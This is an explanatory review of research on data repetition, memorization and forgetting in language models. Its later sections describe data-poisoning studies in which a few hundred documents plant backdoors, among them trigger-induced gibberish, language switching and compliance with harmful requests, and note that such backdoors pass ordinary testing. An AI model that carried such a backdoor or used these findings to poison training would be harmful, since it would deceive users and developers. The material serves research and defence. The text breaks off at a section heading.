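In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic trained each model on 100 billion tokens. Most of the tokens were new, and the rest were repeats of a small subset of the data. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one about half its size. Repeating a larger subset fewer times did less damage, as did repeating a smaller subset many more times. The damage was worst around the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero.

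Repetition harmed some abilities more than others. With 3% of tokens repeated, the worst setting made models only slightly worse at predicting text in general, as if they were at most 15% smaller. But it made them as bad at copying a paragraph from earlier in the prompt as models a third of their size. It also damaged induction heads, which are parts of the model that help it continue a pattern it has just seen. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the models from generalizing to memorizing.

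Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones got far more training per parameter. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training budgets proportional to model size. They trained six sizes of model, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. Their standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and for most sizes they also tried budgets from a quarter to four times that. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a pool of repeated documents, with the copies scattered at random through the training data.

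The total amount of repetition was thus constant, and the team varied only how concentrated it was. The largest model trained on 344 million × 20 = 6.88 billion tokens, of which about 688 million were repeated. The damage was worst at about 155 repeats, so the pool contained

688 million ÷ 155 ≈ 4.4 million tokens.

That is 0.065% of the training tokens, or about 11,000 pages of 400 tokens each. Repeating a pool of 69 million tokens 10 times, or a pool of 0.69 million tokens 1,000 times, would have filled the same 10% of training.

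Across the different sizes and budgets, the worst setting raised the held-out loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. Such small increases can represent a lot of wasted computing power, because the loss falls slowly as developers add more. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore report a compute-equivalent loss:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (compute that would reach the same held-out loss without repetition ÷ compute actually used)

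A value of 0 means that repetition wasted no computing power. The worst values for the six model sizes, from smallest to largest, were 0.19, 0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.33. For the largest model, this means that a run without repetition could have done as well with about two thirds of the computing power. On the team's fitted curve, cutting this model's computing power by a third raises the loss only from about 2.93 to 3.01.

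These values are rough estimates because the team ran each setting once and fitted the curve's three adjustable constants to only six runs without repetition. The peak in the middle is better established because it appeared at every size, though it was often broad.

### How does the most damaging pool grow with the model?

Larger models suffered most from fewer repeats of a larger pool. For the model with 34 million parameters the worst point was about 1,400 repeats of some 50,000 tokens, compared with 155 repeats of 4.4 million tokens for the largest. Training for longer at a given size made little difference to the worst number of repeats. Chudnovsky and colleagues summarize the trend as

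most damaging pool ∝ *N*^1.84

where *N* is again the number of parameters. Suppose that *N* doubles and the developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter. The number of training tokens doubles, and the compute, which is proportional to parameters times tokens, rises fourfold. The most damaging pool grows by a factor of 2^1.84, or about 3.6. It therefore grows faster than the training data but slightly slower than the compute. In the abstract of their preprint, the team wrote that it "grows more quickly than compute", but their own fit gives compute to the power 0.93. Chudnovsky and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract on the conference's website.

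The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a pool that grows faster than the training data must eventually exceed the 10% of tokens set aside for it. On the fitted trend, the worst number of repeats would fall to one, meaning no repetition, at around 60 billion parameters. The exponent may also depend on how researchers count parameters. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back contain about 85% of the parameters in the smallest model but only half of those in the largest. Without these tables, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest, rather than 10 times.

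Repeating a much smaller share of the training data should do less damage. Chai and Xiong also trained models on partly repeated data, with up to 32 repeats. In their fitted formula, the harm is roughly proportional to the repeated share of the tokens for a given model, budget and number of repeats. A few repeated documents could therefore become well memorized without visibly changing the model's general performance.

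### Why is the damage worst in the middle?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in the middle of the range the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using a large part of its capacity. A later measurement by Morris and colleagues makes this doubtful. At the 3.6 bits per parameter they found, a model with 344 million parameters can store about 1.2 billion bits. Its loss is 2.93 nats, or 4.2 bits, per token, so memorizing a pool of 4.4 million tokens word for word would take about 19 million bits, less than 2% of that capacity. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that lack of capacity is not the main problem.

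Chudnovsky and colleagues offer a statistical explanation based on linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a program learns to predict house prices from floor area, age and other listed features, but the listings leave out the view, which also affects the price. If the program learns from 100 different houses, the effects of good and bad views largely cancel out. But with 100 copies of one house with a sea view, nothing cancels, so the program wrongly attributes the extra price to that house's listed features.

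The difference grows quickly with the number of copies. If the view adds an error with a variance of 1 to each price, the combined error from 100 different houses has a variance of 100. For 100 copies of one house it is 100² = 10,000. In general, *r* copies of an example get *r* times the weight in the calculation but contribute *r*² times the variance. This leads to the team's formula for the expected error on new examples:

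expected error = *v* × [1 + tr(*A*⁻¹*BA*⁻¹)], with *A* = *C*ᵤ + *rC*ᵣ and *B* = *C*ᵤ + *r*²*C*ᵣ

Here *v* is the variance due to the unlisted features, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrices *C*ᵤ and *C*ᵣ summarize the listed features of the unique and the repeated examples. Without repetition, *r* is 1, so *A* and *B* are equal, and the second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. Repetition adds error because *B* grows faster than *A*.

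The harm falls again at the other extreme, where a few examples are each repeated many times. The total amount of repetition is fixed, so more copies of each example mean fewer different repeated examples. A program with many adjustable weights can fit a handful of repeated houses exactly by using only a few combinations of those weights, and the unique houses still determine the rest. Repetition does the most harm between the extremes, where each repeated example has enough copies to distort the fit and there are enough of these examples to distort much of it.

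The team derived the formula exactly but used simulations to find the peak. As in the language models, the peak moved to larger pools when the model had more weights. Linear regression has none of a language model's internal mechanisms, so the peak doesn't require anything specific to language models. This makes the statistical explanation plausible for language models but doesn't prove it.

### Repetition in post-training

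Developers often use far more epochs in post-training, where a dataset may contain only hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to use more examples or to repeat a few. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on questions with long worked solutions written by another model. They tried eight combinations of dataset size and epoch count, each totalling 51,200 steps with one example per step. They tested the resulting models on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

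| Epochs | Different examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

Training for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the test. Scores stopped improving at about the point where the model had memorized its training examples. Two smaller sets of results suggest that the benefit has a limit, because the Qwen3 models tested got worse with further repetition. The 4-billion-parameter version's average score fell from 29.1% after eight epochs to 12.4% after 128.

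These results are consistent with the pretraining studies, because held-out loss rose here too, even as the models got better at solving problems. Part of that improvement came from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B reached the end of its answer in 24% of attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The team suggests that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had, but leaves the cause as an open problem.

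*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this result with a larger model. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.7% on AIME after eight epochs on about 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0% after one epoch on 20,000. Both runs used the same number of training steps and the same batch size. Eight epochs on all 20,000 examples gave the best score, 66.0%, but took eight times as much training. More distinct examples therefore still help when developers have enough compute to repeat them.

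### What happens to a rare row in a small dataset?

The token figures in the table come from a test in which the model predicts each token given the correct preceding text. They are not rates of word-for-word recitation. Small gains per token compound over a recited passage. If errors are independent, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right rises from 2% after 8 epochs to 36% after 16.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that this accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on the size of the dataset. After 16 epochs, it was nearly perfect with either 200 or 3,200 examples. Each example's rate was 16 times higher in the smaller set, but its exposure count was the same in both, so in this range the count mattered much more than the rate.

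A single unusual row would probably also be memorized after enough epochs, though the team did not test this. Sixteen epochs may not be enough, because the figures are averages over 200 training examples. If all the examples were equally long, the average could be 98% with 184 of them perfect and 16 still at 75%, about the level after one epoch. An unusual row could easily be among those 16, since training on the other examples does little to help the model learn it. An average of 100.0% after 32 epochs almost rules out such exceptions. The inference is weaker for training with large batches, where each row shares its training steps with many others.

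Current practice falls on both sides of this range. Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, while LIMO, a model trained on a curated reasoning set, was trained for 15. If the pattern in the table carries over, one odd row would probably leave only a faint trace in Olmo 3 and be largely memorized by LIMO. Whether a few poisoned rows would also create a working backdoor is a separate question.

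## Is a rare example forgotten if it is diluted or not seen again?

A language model's memory of a rare text usually fades when training continues on other text. Adding other data to a corpus therefore weakens memorization even if the number of copies of the rare text stays the same. Memory of copies seen early in training also has longer to fade. Much of the best evidence comes from the Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues built to separate the effects of number of copies, corpus size, model size and timing.

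### How the Hubble experiment worked

The main experiment used eight models, one for each combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus, with and without inserted texts. The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, court records, biographies of invented people, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The team randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer different counts for the smaller collections.

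In ordinary web data, the texts with the most copies tend to be licences and boilerplate, which are easy to predict even without repetition. Hubble avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. A text with 256 copies differed only by chance from a text with none, so if the model memorized it better, the copies were the reason.

The team placed each copy between two ordinary documents and never split it across training sequences. The inserted texts made up too little of the corpus to harm the models' general abilities. They also barely interfered with one another. Three extra 1B models, each trained with only one category of inserted text, memorized that category about as well as the model trained on all the categories.

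Training took 48,000 gradient steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger, so a text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer.

### The same copies in a larger corpus

On nearly all the tests, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens had a weaker memory of texts that appeared a given number of times than the 8B model trained on 100 billion. The longer run produced a better model overall, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference.

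Wei and colleagues found that 16 copies of a text had less effect in the larger corpus than in the smaller one. They conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, which is a slightly stronger claim than their results support. If only the rate mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller, but they didn't test this.

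Model size had the opposite effect. Among models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model at every number of copies and needed fewer copies to show any memorization. For passages from little-read books, a membership test based on the loss reached an AUC of 0.73 after 64 copies in the 1B model and after 16 in the 8B model. After a single copy, the AUC was 0.52 for the 1B model and 0.54 for the 8B model, both close to guessing.

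Models trained on 100 billion tokens still did better on questions from PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, three standard tests of knowledge and common sense, if they had seen those questions only once in training. They mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests, so they had memorized answers without improving at the task.

The amount of dilution that appears to be enough for a model to forget an example depends on the test. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed memory of Wikipedia passages with 4 copies, while word-for-word extraction detected none until there were 16 copies.

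How well a model remembers an example also depends on whether the copies are identical. Wei and colleagues trained further models on biographies, replacing each exact copy with a new paraphrase. Given all but one of a person's details and a list of candidates for the last, the 8B model trained on exact copies picked the right one 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the 8B model trained on paraphrases. When the test supplied only a name, training on many paraphrases worked better than training on as many exact copies, but only for the 8B model. The 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details at all, and models of both sizes trained on paraphrased exam questions answered the original questions no better than chance.

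### When the model grows with the data

Dilution has a clear effect when the corpus grows but the model doesn't. Developers often enlarge both, and Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of dilution in that case in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* "Contamination" here means that test questions have ended up in the training data. The team trained models on educational web pages, added questions from seven tests at random positions, and held out 10,000 similar questions. They measured memorization as the gap in accuracy between the added questions and the held-out ones.

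With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, dilution reduced the effect of repeated exposure, as it did in Hubble. Twelve exposures to a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the model trained on twice the compute-optimal data budget of 20 tokens per parameter, but made no measurable difference at 15 times that budget. With the data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four exposures raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

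The next table shows accuracy when every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so that the data grew in proportion to the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens (approx.) | Unseen questions | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 144 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
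| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The largest model trained on about 13 times as much text as the smallest, so each question's rate was 13 times lower. Four exposures nevertheless added about 16 points in the largest model and only 6 in the smallest. The larger model's stronger memory had more than made up for the dilution. (This is also one reason why dilution can be real even though the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their data grow together.)

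Many recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues put the open model OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the compute-optimal budget and Llama 3 70B at more than 10 times. A few copies of a text should matter much less in such models than the table suggests.

### Early and late exposures

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Each model received all its inserted texts within a single half or quarter of the run. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than the standard model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

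The team also measured memorization during training, using Wikipedia passages and headlines that each appeared 256 times. Memorization rose while the copies continued, peaked when they stopped, and then fell despite the many exposures.

Late copies had two advantages in this experiment: they were more recent and closer together. Fitting 256 copies into a quarter of the run means one every 47 steps instead of every 188. The experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed. Bordt and colleagues found that their models overfitted more to examples repeated throughout training than to any others, including those seen at the end. The two studies used different models, texts and training lengths, so the advantage of late copies may not be general.

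No timing runs used the 8B model either. A larger model might retain early texts better, since several measurements below suggest that larger models forget more slowly.

### Why memory fades between exposures

Each exposure makes a text more probable, and later gradient steps on other texts undo part of that gain. If the text appears again, the new gain adds to what remains of the old one.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this process directly. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, adding 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Of these passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times as exact copies, and 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between exposures. After every step, the team measured the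 probability the model assigned to short phrases that completed facts from the passages.

The probability jumped after each exposure and declined until the next, but the gains accumulated over the ten exposures. Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but their gains faded faster. By step 2,000, about a thousand steps after the last exposure, the probabilities were similar for both.

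A simple model shows why the spacing matters so much. Suppose that every exposure raises the log-probability of a text by *g*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated gain is left when the next exposure comes. After many exposures, the gain just after each one settles at

*g* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If 80% of the gain survives each gap between exposures, the total settles at 5*g*. If added data makes the gaps five times as long and the gain keeps shrinking at the same rate, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, survives each gap, and the total settles at 1.5*g*. A model that needs a total gain of 3*g* to recite the text would reach it at the fifth exposure in the smaller corpus but never in the larger one.

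This model exaggerates the loss over long gaps, because real forgetting slows down. Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain still present fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

change in share retained ≈ −*a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two times after the last peak, measured in steps. For exact copies in the 7B model, *a* was about 0.25 at the middle of the three starting points, after 500 billion tokens of earlier training. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the original gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and about another quarter between 100 and 1,000. For paraphrases, *a* was 0.21.

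The team extended these lines and estimated that the gain from exact copies would disappear completely after about 105 billion tokens for the 7B model and 40 billion for the 1B model. These are long extrapolations, because the team trained for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure.

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold. If the gap between encounters with a fact is longer than the time the resulting gain in probability takes to disappear, the fact never becomes probable enough for the model to state it, however long training lasts. The Hubble results roughly fit this. In the 500-billion-token corpus, a text with 4 copies appeared every 125 billion tokens on average, and the simple loss test barely detected such book passages in the 8B model (AUC 0.56). Texts with 16 copies appeared about every 31 billion tokens on average and were much easier to detect.

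### What makes forgetting faster or slower?

Smaller batches speed up forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure raised the probability more, but the gain faded faster. The extrapolated number of training tokens before the gain disappeared completely was dozens of times smaller. A rare fact would therefore have to appear much more often in small-batch training for the model to keep it.

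A lower learning rate slows forgetting because later steps change the parameters less. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), an image classifier's learning rate dropped tenfold partway through training. The classifier forgot images it had seen just before the drop much more slowly than images it saw just after. Chang and colleagues likewise traced slower forgetting late in OLMo's training to its lower learning rate, since the difference disappeared when they held the rate constant. Learning rates usually fall during pretraining, which helps the model remember texts from the last part of a run.

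Weight decay also wears down old updates, because it keeps shrinking the parameters. By itself, it leaves this share of an earlier update:

share left = (1 − *η*₁*λ*) × (1 − *η*₂*λ*) × … × (1 − *η*ₖ*λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay and *η*₁ to *η*ₖ are the learning rates of the *k* steps since the update. With the settings that Wei and colleagues report, an update from the start of the 100-billion-token run would shrink to about 35% of its original size by the end. In the 500-billion-token run it would shrink to about 0.5%.

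Weight decay is only part of the explanation. In the timing runs, an update from the end of the first quarter would have kept more than half its size by the end of training, yet the final model showed no memory of the texts from that quarter. Training on other text must have caused much of the forgetting. This agrees with Bordt and colleagues, who found that models forget faster than weight decay alone would predict, and that new data is an important cause. They used the weight decay calculation to estimate forgetting in models too expensive to retrain, and concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the data from the start of its training.

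### How long does a memory last?

The answer depends on the number of exposures and the size of the model. Jagielski and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters on web text and inserted strings of random tokens in a single batch, with between 1 and 100 copies of each string. They then ranked each inserted string by its loss among similar strings that the model had never seen, and calculated

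score = log₂(number of candidate strings ÷ rank of the inserted string)

A string in the middle of the ranking scores 1, the same as guessing. The inserted strings reached about 2, the edge of the top quarter, and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. Strings with more copies took longer to fall back.

The memory in that experiment was weak from the start, so we can learn little from its disappearance about how models forget well-memorized text. The same study's speech recognition model is more informative. Phrases inserted 20 times each into its training data scored 14 when the team removed them. After 10,000 more training steps the score had fallen to 5.6, meaning the phrases were about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, still slightly above the score for phrases the model had never seen.

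Bordt and colleagues tested whether a language model forgets test questions it has seen repeatedly. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, added the questions during the next 2.5 billion, and then continued without them. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on all the questions it had seen, including those it had seen only four times. After 12.5 billion, it had lost the advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times.

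They also added test questions to OLMo-7B's training data partway through pretraining. Four exposures raised its accuracy on those questions by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 further steps, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points. At OLMo's usual batch size of about 4 million tokens, 25,000 steps is about 105 billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues extrapolated complete loss at the same point. The match is partly luck, since one team measured accuracy and the other probability, but it makes the extrapolation more believable.

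The 1-billion-parameter OLMo forgot about six times as fast as the 7-billion-parameter one, which is close to the ratio of their sizes. Together with Chang and colleagues' estimates, this suggests that larger language models need fewer exposures to learn rare texts and retain them for longer. Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect in image classifiers, possibly because even their smallest was large enough to memorize well.

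### Can forgotten text come back?

A model that fails to recite a text may still contain information about it. Duan and colleagues looked for such cases by testing Pythia 1B and Amber 7B on their once-seen passages at different points in training. They gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn its continuation into the correct next 64 tokens. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia saved every 3,000 steps, from step 10,000 to step 43,000.

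Individual passages became easier to recite about as often as they became harder, and the average number of edits showed no trend. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the team had found no further exposure. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. The longer range gave the same result as the first version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), which covered only steps 10,000 to 20,000.

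The team then tried to recover the passages without any training. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a small amount of random noise to each copy's parameters, and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the passages that the model would later recite on its own, but not those that stayed unmemorized or that the model had not yet reached in training. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not work reliably. But the latent passages had a noticeably lower loss than the others, so a tester could detect them without altering the model.

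This is evidence that failed extraction doesn't prove forgetting. It is weaker evidence that a single exposure can last indefinitely, because the passages may have had uncounted near-duplicates. If these kept appearing, the model may have been relearning the passages instead of recovering them. The comparison with passages not yet seen doesn't rule this out, because the team did not choose the unseen passages for having similar variants. The tests also covered less than a third of Pythia's training.

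The results of Duan and colleagues are compatible with the evidence for fading. The other studies mostly measured averages over many texts, and an average can fall to chance level while a few texts remain memorized.

Whether a trace is detectable also depends on what the tester knows. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier. A tester who knew all the training data and its exact order could repeat the training with and without a given example and compare the results with the real model. This tester could still tell with about 97% accuracy whether the model had trained on the example, long after testers without that knowledge could no longer detect it. The example had permanently changed the parameters, but the random order of the other data hid the change from those testers.

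The team also analysed a much simpler learning problem, estimating an average from random samples. They proved that the evidence left by one early example shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k* after *k* further steps, if the tester doesn't know the later samples. The proof doesn't cover language models, and the team stresses that its experiments cannot prove forgetting, since a better test might still find a trace of the example.

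### Is there a minimum rate for learning?

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) reports that dilution can have an abrupt effect, unlike the gradual loss described so far. A model learns almost nothing from a small, fact-rich source that makes up less than a critical share of the training mixture, but far more once the source exceeds that share. A similar jump occurs when the mixture stays the same and the model grows, so a larger model can learn from a source that a smaller one misses. The critical share follows a power law in model size.

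Fading between exposures could produce such a threshold, as in the simple model above, where the gain settles too low for recitation. Limited capacity could also produce one. A model reduces its overall loss most by using its parameters for what appears most often, which may leave none for facts that each appear very rarely.

How often each fact appears matters, as well as the source's share of the corpus. Suppose a source makes up 1% of a trillion-token corpus, or 10 billion tokens, and stating a fact takes 100 tokens. If the source contains a million different facts, each can appear 100 times. If it contains 100 million, each appears once, and the model may learn hardly any of them even though the source is the same size.

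Conversely, a text can be a tiny part of the corpus and still be memorized if it is repeated enough times. In Hubble, 256 copies of a book passage of about 250 tokens together made up roughly one token in 8 million of the larger corpus. The 8B model's loss perfectly separated such passages from passages that were not in its training data.

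## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

A few hundred poisoned documents can give a language model a simple backdoor, even if they make up less than 0.0002% of its training data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew together, but it does depend on the planted behaviour and the training method. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading models.

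### Why large models seemed safer

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. In a 2024 study, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. If this assumption were true, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more poisoned examples. Anthropic argued in its summary of the 2025 study that experiments based on percentages use volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

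But larger models also learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset.) Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to help with harmful requests, another taught them a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

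Larger models learned significantly more of the harmful behaviour and of the bias. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13). In Gemma 2, one of the eight model families, larger models seemed to learn less than smaller ones. Excluding that family makes the backdoor trend significant, but the team singled it out after seeing the results. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a higher poisoning rate always meant more poisoned examples, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of rate and number.

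Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues planted 100 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made the planted error more than twice as often as the smallest model. Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment, the largest model was the least affected.

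### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues held each number of poisoned documents fixed while varying model size and the amount of training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the compute-optimal budget of 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that budget, which made eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

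The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. The documents had different texts and shared only the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

To measure success, the team gave each model the openings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. If text has a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large meant the text was noticeably degraded.

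With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. (The measure is an average, so it doesn't give the share of triggered prompts that produced gibberish, and we can't compare it directly with the attack success rates in other studies.)

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The next table compares this total with the compute-optimal training data at each model size, and gives the number of such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of that data.

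| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

These results rule out the idea that the number of poisoned documents has to grow in proportion to the training data. Backdooring the 600-million-parameter model took more than 100 documents. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as much data, so proportional growth would have required more than 2,100 documents, but 250 were enough.

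The number of poisoned documents needed may still vary with model size. At each size, 100 documents failed and 250 worked, so the threshold lies between the two and could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. Measurements during training suggest that the real difference is smaller, because models of different sizes developed the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. The match was closest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

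### Rate, density and separate gradient steps

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B from a version saved halfway through. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, a more specific change than producing gibberish. The team measured the attack success rate and how often the model switched without the trigger or after a similar phrase.

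In one experiment, the rate of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those trained at lower poisoning rates had seen far more clean text.

When the team raised the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch from 10% up to 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. The team suggests that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples spread over a hundred batches influence a hundred steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced, while the same examples in two batches influence only two steps.

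Another of their experiments fits this hypothesis. They took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, so the amount of earlier training on clean data made no difference. Those four batches of 1,024 contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, whereas 250 were enough in the main experiment, where they were spread over up to 250 steps. The models and behaviours differed, so this is only a rough comparison. But it suggests that the number of poisoned examples is a good guide to whether a backdoor forms only when they are thinly spread, as Souly and colleagues expect them to be in realistic attacks.

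A developer would be unlikely to notice such a backdoor in ordinary testing. One poisoned Pythia model came within a percentage point of the original's accuracy on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### How fast the backdoor faded

The team then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. They drew no general rule from this because they tried only three mixtures, and one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

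In a separate run, Pythia trained on five fully poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining, then on clean data for the remaining steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, the same pattern Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, but this soon almost stopped.

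These tests cover a short period. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, slightly more than 1% of its pretraining. The 72 models trained from scratch don't show what happens over longer periods either, because when 250 documents are scattered at random, the last one usually falls in the final 1% of training, which leaves the model little time to forget.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

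Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones and trained for one epoch. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it. The team summarized these runs with a formula:

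attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Here *n* is the dataset size and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. As *k* grows, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero and the attack success rate approaches 86%. Reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that many other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside the range they tested.

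They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using both the harmful-request and language-switching backdoors. For language switching, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at a rate 16 times as high. A threshold measured at one learning rate may therefore be several times too high or too low at another, even on the same data.

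The position of the poisoned examples in training also mattered. Llama mostly lost the backdoor if they all came at the start, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. A hundred poisoned examples at the end worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but had little effect if it had fallen close to zero by then.

### Do other experiments find the same number?

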